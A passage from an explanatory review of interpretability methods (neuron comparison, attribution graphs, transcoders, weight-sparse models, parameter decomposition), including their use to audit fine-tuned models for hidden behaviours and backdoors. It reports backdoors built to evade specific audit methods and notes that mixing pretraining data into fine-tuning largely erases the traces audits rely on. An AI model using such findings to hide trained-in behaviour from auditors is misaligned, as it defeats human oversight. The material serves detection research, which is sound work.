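The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap used it to identify the neurons behind each behaviour and to build auditing methods that work from the weights.

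They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions written for the base model should often still apply. If fine-tuning regularly gave neurons new functions, an auditor would know which neurons had changed but would have no reliable labels for them.

A list of the neurons that changed most during fine-tuning is useful to an auditor even without a circuit. If those neurons all concern one company, for example, the auditor knows what to ask the model about. But the list doesn't show how a trigger leads to a behaviour, or whether the same neurons also do something harmless that the developer wants to keep. The method also requires access to the base model, and it can't find a problem that was there before fine-tuning.

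Shone and Dunlap also tried other safety tasks, choosing neurons for each by looking at the texts that activate them, their automated descriptions and what they add to the output, without training anything. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped show how methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge can merely hide it.

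Other ways of comparing models don't rely on neurons. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses only the two models' outputs to list the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. It found tokens related to the training objective even when the relevant examples were hidden among normal-looking data, and it could separate two topics when a model had been trained on both. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) brings together methods that compare weights or activations. It extracts a few directions from the difference at each layer and turns each into a ranked list of tokens. It also tests the methods on backdoors designed to evade particular methods.

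The case for neurons would be stronger if someone gave auditors the same models and compared how often they succeeded with each method. Changed neurons should have an advantage when a few tokens can't sum up the behaviour. For a model trained to promote one product, the auditor may learn just as much from a list of tokens, with less work.

All these methods may also look better in tests than in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that training a model on one narrow subject changes its activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, clearly enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning data largely removed these traces. The study included models with emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, two of the three problems that Shone and Dunlap examined, so neuron comparison could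 face the same difficulty. Repeating their audits on models trained with mixed data would show how much the method depends on unusually clear traces.

### How much of a model anyone understands

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, put researchers' understanding of top models at less than 0.01%. According to *Media Monitor*, he also thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

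Hilton's estimate and Goodfire's 10.3% may be compatible, because they are percentages of different things. Goodfire counts prompts, and a prompt can qualify even when most of the computation behind it is unexplained. Counting parameters gives much smaller percentages. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement have about 2.5 million weights, or 0.03% of Llama's parameters. In a model with a trillion parameters, 0.01% would be 100 million, or about 40 circuits of that size. Nobody has published 40 such circuits for one of the top models, so the estimate is reasonable if Hilton means something like a share of parameters.

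A researcher at Transluce has raised a different doubt, that readable neurons and sparse circuits were still not enough to explain complex behaviours. The remark carries some weight because people at Transluce have had good reasons to want neurons to be enough. Transluce produced the neuron descriptions of Choi and colleagues, and two of its researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, also worked on the circuits for agreement and state capitals.

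In the experiment with leftover pills, the researchers found neurons that strongly affected Llama's advice, but they did not find how the model weighed the user's impatience against the danger. Goodfire's communities don't explain this either, since most of them help to choose a word, a suffix or a bracket. A model's advice about pills depends on many such choices over several sentences, and no one has shown how to turn an explanation of each token into an explanation of the advice.

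The third objection, from testingthewaters, is that how easy interpretation looks depends on the choice of prompts. The proposed test on invented patterns, for example, would generate a random process with hidden states, show the model a list of recent observations and have it predict the next one. The model can't have memorised the answer, so an explanation would have to cover how the model learns from the prompt.

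Goodfire's coverage figures are open to this objection. The communities explained almost exactly the same share of new prompts as of the prompts used to find them, which is good evidence that the communities weren't just products of particular texts. But both sets of prompts came from the same sources. The extra material included code and quizzes, but no nonsense text, attempts to get round safety training, or system prompts.

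The mix also affects the total. Suppose communities explained 20% of prompts in code and 8% of all others. Coverage of the same model would be 9.2% on a collection that was one tenth code and 14% on one that was half code. A separate figure for each kind of text would be more informative than a single percentage. Adding figures for the texts that testingthewaters suggests would also take little compute, because the communities already exist and the tests need only a few extra runs per prompt.

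Some of the researchers best placed to reverse-engineer a whole model have turned to other work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These are reasons for urgency and don't imply that full reverse-engineering is impossible, but it will progress more slowly if fewer people work on it, unless agents can take over much of the work.

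### What agents could add

Cammarata hopes that large numbers of agents experimenting on readable neurons will do much of this work. He calls his retrained version of InceptionV1, an image classifier, the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. That is one expert's impression, and image classifiers don't have to store arbitrary facts or carry out instructions. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that readable neurons are not a full solution.

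Communities could make the agents' job much smaller. At the made-up price of ten cents per pair used earlier, examining every pair of neurons in Llama would cost about $10 billion. The 5,281 labelled communities form about 14 million pairs, which would cost $1.4 million, and the agents could skip most of these because the two communities never matter on the same text. But the communities cover so little of what Llama does that mapping every interaction between them would give a detailed account of only a small part of the model.

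There is already good evidence that automated systems can run simple experiments on a very large scale. The *Neuron Persona Library* tested every neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model in both directions, and GPT-5.6 Terra sorted thousands of communities. In both cases, the labelling model judged results from a fixed procedure. It didn't decide what to test next, which is the most important part of Cammarata's proposal. The agents that wrote descriptions for Tigges and colleagues did design their own tests, but each studied a single neuron.

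The best measured results for agents come from auditing. In the study of narrow fine-tuning, an agent that could see the differences in activations was significantly better at identifying what a model had been trained on than agents that could only prompt it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave agents a tool that translates activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Agents with the tool did better than those without it on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

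Both results show that agents can make good use of information from inside a model. But neither involved neurons or circuits, and finding what is wrong with a model is easier than explaining how it works. An auditing agent can also check its answer against what the researchers trained into the model. An agent that proposes a circuit for an unexplained behaviour has no known answer to check against, so its work needs the same controls as anyone else's.

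Researchers could use Goodfire's search to measure whether agents do any better. They could give agents a sample of the prompts that the communities left unexplained and let the agents propose new groups of neurons, including groups that span several tokens. They could then count how many of these groups, and how many shuffled groups, pass the necessity and sufficiency tests on texts the agents hadn't seen. If coverage of retrieval and computation rose well above one prompt in 600, that would support Cammarata's view much more strongly than labelling another million neurons.

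## Circuits built from units other than neurons

Researchers had readable units before anyone reconsidered neurons as the units of circuits. By 2025 they were tracing circuits through learned features, most of which they could describe. If unreadable neurons had been the main obstacle to reverse-engineering, these circuits should have been fairly easy to understand.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

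An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one token of one text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the model's MLPs. Each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
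2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which stay fixed from then on. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, add an error term to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the answer, then group similar features by hand.

The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output in layer $\ell$ is

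$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features in layer $\ell'$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors they write to layer $\ell$. With attention and normalisation frozen, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input, so the edges have a clear meaning on that prompt.

The error terms guarantee that the rebuilt model gives the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Without them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched its most likely next token about half the time. The test excluded prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, where its confidence was above 80%.

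Step 4 requires much of the work. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Some of these nodes can be merged. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merged the three into a "supernode". They tried several ways to automate the merging, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

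Researchers used such a graph to find the separate paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers, then tested them on 36 + 59. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the explanation was only partly right.

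### Why most prompts remained unexplained

Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said this share was hard to measure precisely, and the examples they published came from the successes. When Anthropic announced the work, it said each prompt took a few hours of effort, even if it was only tens of words long.

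Unreadable features were one problem with the graphs. The graphs also failed on prompts like the one about Aunt Sally because they don't explain attention. Later work partly fills this gap.

Error terms can also hide the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal. Neuron circuits avoid this problem because they need no error terms for the MLPs.

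A third gap is that the graphs show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features didn't fire. Neuron circuits can have the same gap, because an inactive neuron gets a score of zero when researchers measure activations from zero.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from five organisations replicated and extended the method. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, so people outside the large laboratories can now draw such graphs.

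### Right answers by the wrong steps

A transcoder can match a model's outputs while getting its steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tested this on a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this.

Suppose that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then promotes "Austin". A cross-layer feature for Dallas can write directly to the later layer, so the Texas feature needn't fire. The model's answer is the same, but one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Anthropic's graph for the Dallas question did include Texas, and the same step appeared in the neuron version, which used no transcoder, so the shortcut evidently didn't replace the step in that case. Lange and colleagues report only preliminary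 evidence of the problem in real language models.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through many layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain of Copenhagen features to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the model does build up the answer gradually, the graph no longer shows those steps.

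A transcoder is also limited in which steps it can show, because each of its units adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. For example, a unit might be meant to fire only when two numbers add up to 5. Its total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 must equal its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers. If the unit fires at any total above zero, and it fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

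A gated neuron doesn't have this limit, because it multiplies two sums. Suppose its gate and up sums are both 2 for 1 + 4, both −2 for 2 + 3, and both 0 for the other two. Its activations are then 3.52, 0.48, 0 and 0, so it responds only when the answer is 5. A transcoder imitating this neuron would need extra units, and the graph might show intermediate steps that the model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate steps, including a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", but they attribute them to a design that the transcoder shares with their model, so these steps may be real.

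### Errors, splitting and training costs

Learned features can have a large reconstruction error. The normalised error was about 22% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, which had 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token.

The usual ways of reporting such errors can make them look harmless. A commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives the example of a model whose loss rises from 2 to 3 when an SAE is inserted, and to 13 when the activations are set to zero instead. The SAE "recovers" 10 of the 11 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 91%, but the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token still falls from about 13.5% to 5% with the SAE inserted.

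Bushnaq prefers to judge an SAE by how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. The best result he knew of came from an SAE with 16 million entries. Substituting its output for the activations of one layer of GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A circuit needs such substitutions in many layers, which could raise the loss further.

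The error terms can also contain much of a circuit's computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes feature circuits that researchers had made small enough to interpret but whose faithfulness was only 0.21. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

A larger dictionary reduces the error but leads to feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A researcher looking for the step "say during" would find different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same circuit for all of them.

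Splitting can lead to absorption, where a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. A dictionary might have a feature for US cities that doesn't fire on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. A circuit for a question about New York would then seem to be missing the step "this is a US city".

There may be no single correct dictionary. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to anything large. If the dictionary has a feature for each animal, the circuits for facts are simple, but a circuit that uses size needs a thousand small connections. A feature for each attribute makes the size circuit simple, but each fact about elephants then needs fifty connections. Bushnaq expects the network's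 own coordinates, including its neurons, to be poor units for the same reason.

Training is another cost, although not an enormous one for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $11,500. Describing the features could cost $230,000 at the price per unit that Transluce paid for neurons, about eleven times as much as describing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues add that learned features are awkward for studying how a model changes during training, since each new version may need further dictionary training.

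### Concepts that neurons blur

The main argument for using learned features despite these drawbacks is that they can separate concepts that share a neuron. For example, a dictionary can have one feature for "iy" and another for "do it yourself", so a graph can show which of the two is active.

Ameisen and colleagues found this advantage substantial in their 18-layer model. They compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, after setting weakly activated neurons to zero so that the rest were about as easy to interpret as learned features. Cross-layer transcoders did better than neurons on every measure, including how often they reproduced the model's top prediction. The researchers still expected graphs of raw neurons to yield many interesting insights.

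The main evidence against this is the agreement experiment, in which neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. The two results are compatible because Ameisen and colleagues required their circuits to reproduce all of the model's next-token predictions and discarded weak activations, while Arora and colleagues required only the right verb form and kept the full range of the chosen neurons' activations. Learned features may therefore give a better readable summary of everything a model does on a token, without giving smaller circuits for a particular behaviour.

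Features can also mix concepts. One that appeared in the graph for Michael Jordan fired more strongly on "synergy". The researchers mislabeled clean features too. After looking at ordinary texts, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, and they corrected this only after plotting its activation on every pair of two-digit numbers. If this can happen in arithmetic, labels for concepts such as "harmful request" probably hide many more distinctions.

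### Models with most of their wiring removed

Learned features simplify a model's units but not necessarily the connections between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify both. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

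The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges between nodes are nonzero weights. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

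The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to attend to the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A second circuit, which closes nested lists, led to a testable prediction. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake on new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than keeping the right answer under ablation.

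The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of having few connections from the effect of specialised neurons, because a neuron with few inputs is also likely to become more specialised. But the circuits were readable even though some of their nodes responded to unrelated things in other texts, which suggests that having few connections helps even when the units aren't fully specialised. The individual connections also seem easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of single nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

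The circuits quickly become more complex, though. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might conceivably find it without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and components left out of the simple explanation add another 1,217. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, which it chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's time.

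The larger obstacle is making weight-sparse models capable. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect this approach to produce a frontier model.

To study existing models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The results are preliminary, but the method offers a way to form hypotheses about an ordinary model from the sparse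 model's simple circuits.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition works on an existing model, but it splits the weights rather than the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the idea, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it less costly and less sensitive to its settings. Current versions write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

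$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. For example, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2)$, a piece turns the input (3, 5) into (0, 6). Splitting an MLP's output matrix by neuron already gives a sum of this form, with one piece per neuron. Parameter decomposition looks for a split that fits the computation better, and it can do the same for attention.

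VPD, the Goodfire method that Linsefors cites as evidence against superposition in neurons, is the most developed version. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained a second network to predict which pieces matter on each token. The pieces that don't matter should be removable in any combination, including the most damaging ones an adversarial search can find.

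This rule matters because errors can cancel. If one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5. VPD must therefore treat both as important. The rule also discourages splitting. If VPD divided one mechanism into ten narrow copies and used one at a time, the adversary could switch on the other nine and make the output far too large. In practice, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces even when the researchers varied the number allowed over an eightfold range, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

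The main decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. Running the model with only the pieces that mattered raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its pretraining. By Bushnaq's measure, this is slightly better than the SAE in GPT-4, although VPD decomposed all the attention and MLP layers of a tiny model, while the SAE replaced activations in one layer of a very large one.

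The claim that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination is only roughly true. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, above the 0.7 that counted as a substantial change in the tests of the "an" neurons. After 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but an explanation that ignores these pieces still needs testing.

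VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did with the same number of active units when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, although VPD's results depended less on whether it was tested the way it was trained. VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of standard transcoders.

VPD contributes most to the study of attention. Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, the same behaviour came from one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, both spread across several heads, so a researcher studying one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

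The method has been hard to scale to the largest models tried so far. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) developed a version called ASPD, which ties each piece of a weight matrix to a learned feature. They applied it to only one attention matrix in one layer of Qwen3-8B. A language model received five texts, four on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and had to identify the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

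VPD learns largely from the model's final output, which may be a poor guide to a matrix in the middle of a deep network. ASPD instead learns from the output of the matrix itself. It drops VPD's requirement about removing pieces in any combination, a requirement that had mixed or negative effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. ASPD therefore gives up VPD's main protection against splitting and also brings back the need to train a dictionary of features.

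Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and traced the well-known circuit that chooses "Mary" in the sentence about flowers. Removing one query piece and one key piece from a head largely stopped it from attending to the repeated name. Some pieces were broader than the known steps; one responded to any token after a name, whereas the circuit uses the token after "John".

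### The four kinds of unit compared

The table compares the approaches by their best results so far. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't a ranking.

| | Neurons | Learned features | Weight-sparse models | Parameter components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability | Good for strong activations, with some neurons doing several jobs | Usually good, but features split and absorb one another | Very good in the simplest circuits, with some mixed nodes | Similar to learned features in a small model, less certain in large ones |
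| Faithfulness | Part of the real model, with near-perfect scores on agreement | Exact only with error terms, and the steps may differ from the model's | Circuits are necessary and sufficient on simple tasks, but in a specially trained model | Add up to the real weights if a small remainder is included, but fail under strong adversarial tests |
| Edges | Numerous, with much interference | Exact sums on one prompt, but often tens of thousands after pruning | Individual nonzero weights, as few as 9 in a circuit | Scores between pieces, with some links readable from the weights |
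| Attention | Usually frozen | Frozen in the original graphs, with partial explanations added later | Included in the circuit | Split into pieces that can span several heads |
| Cost | No substitute to train, about $21,000 to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B | A dictionary for each model, an estimated 3,844 GPU-hours for Gemma 2 9B | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model | A new decomposition for each model, on 2 billion tokens for one matrix of Qwen3-8B |
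| Largest model tried for circuits | Qwen3 32B | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | All of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), and one matrix of Qwen3-8B without a full circuit |
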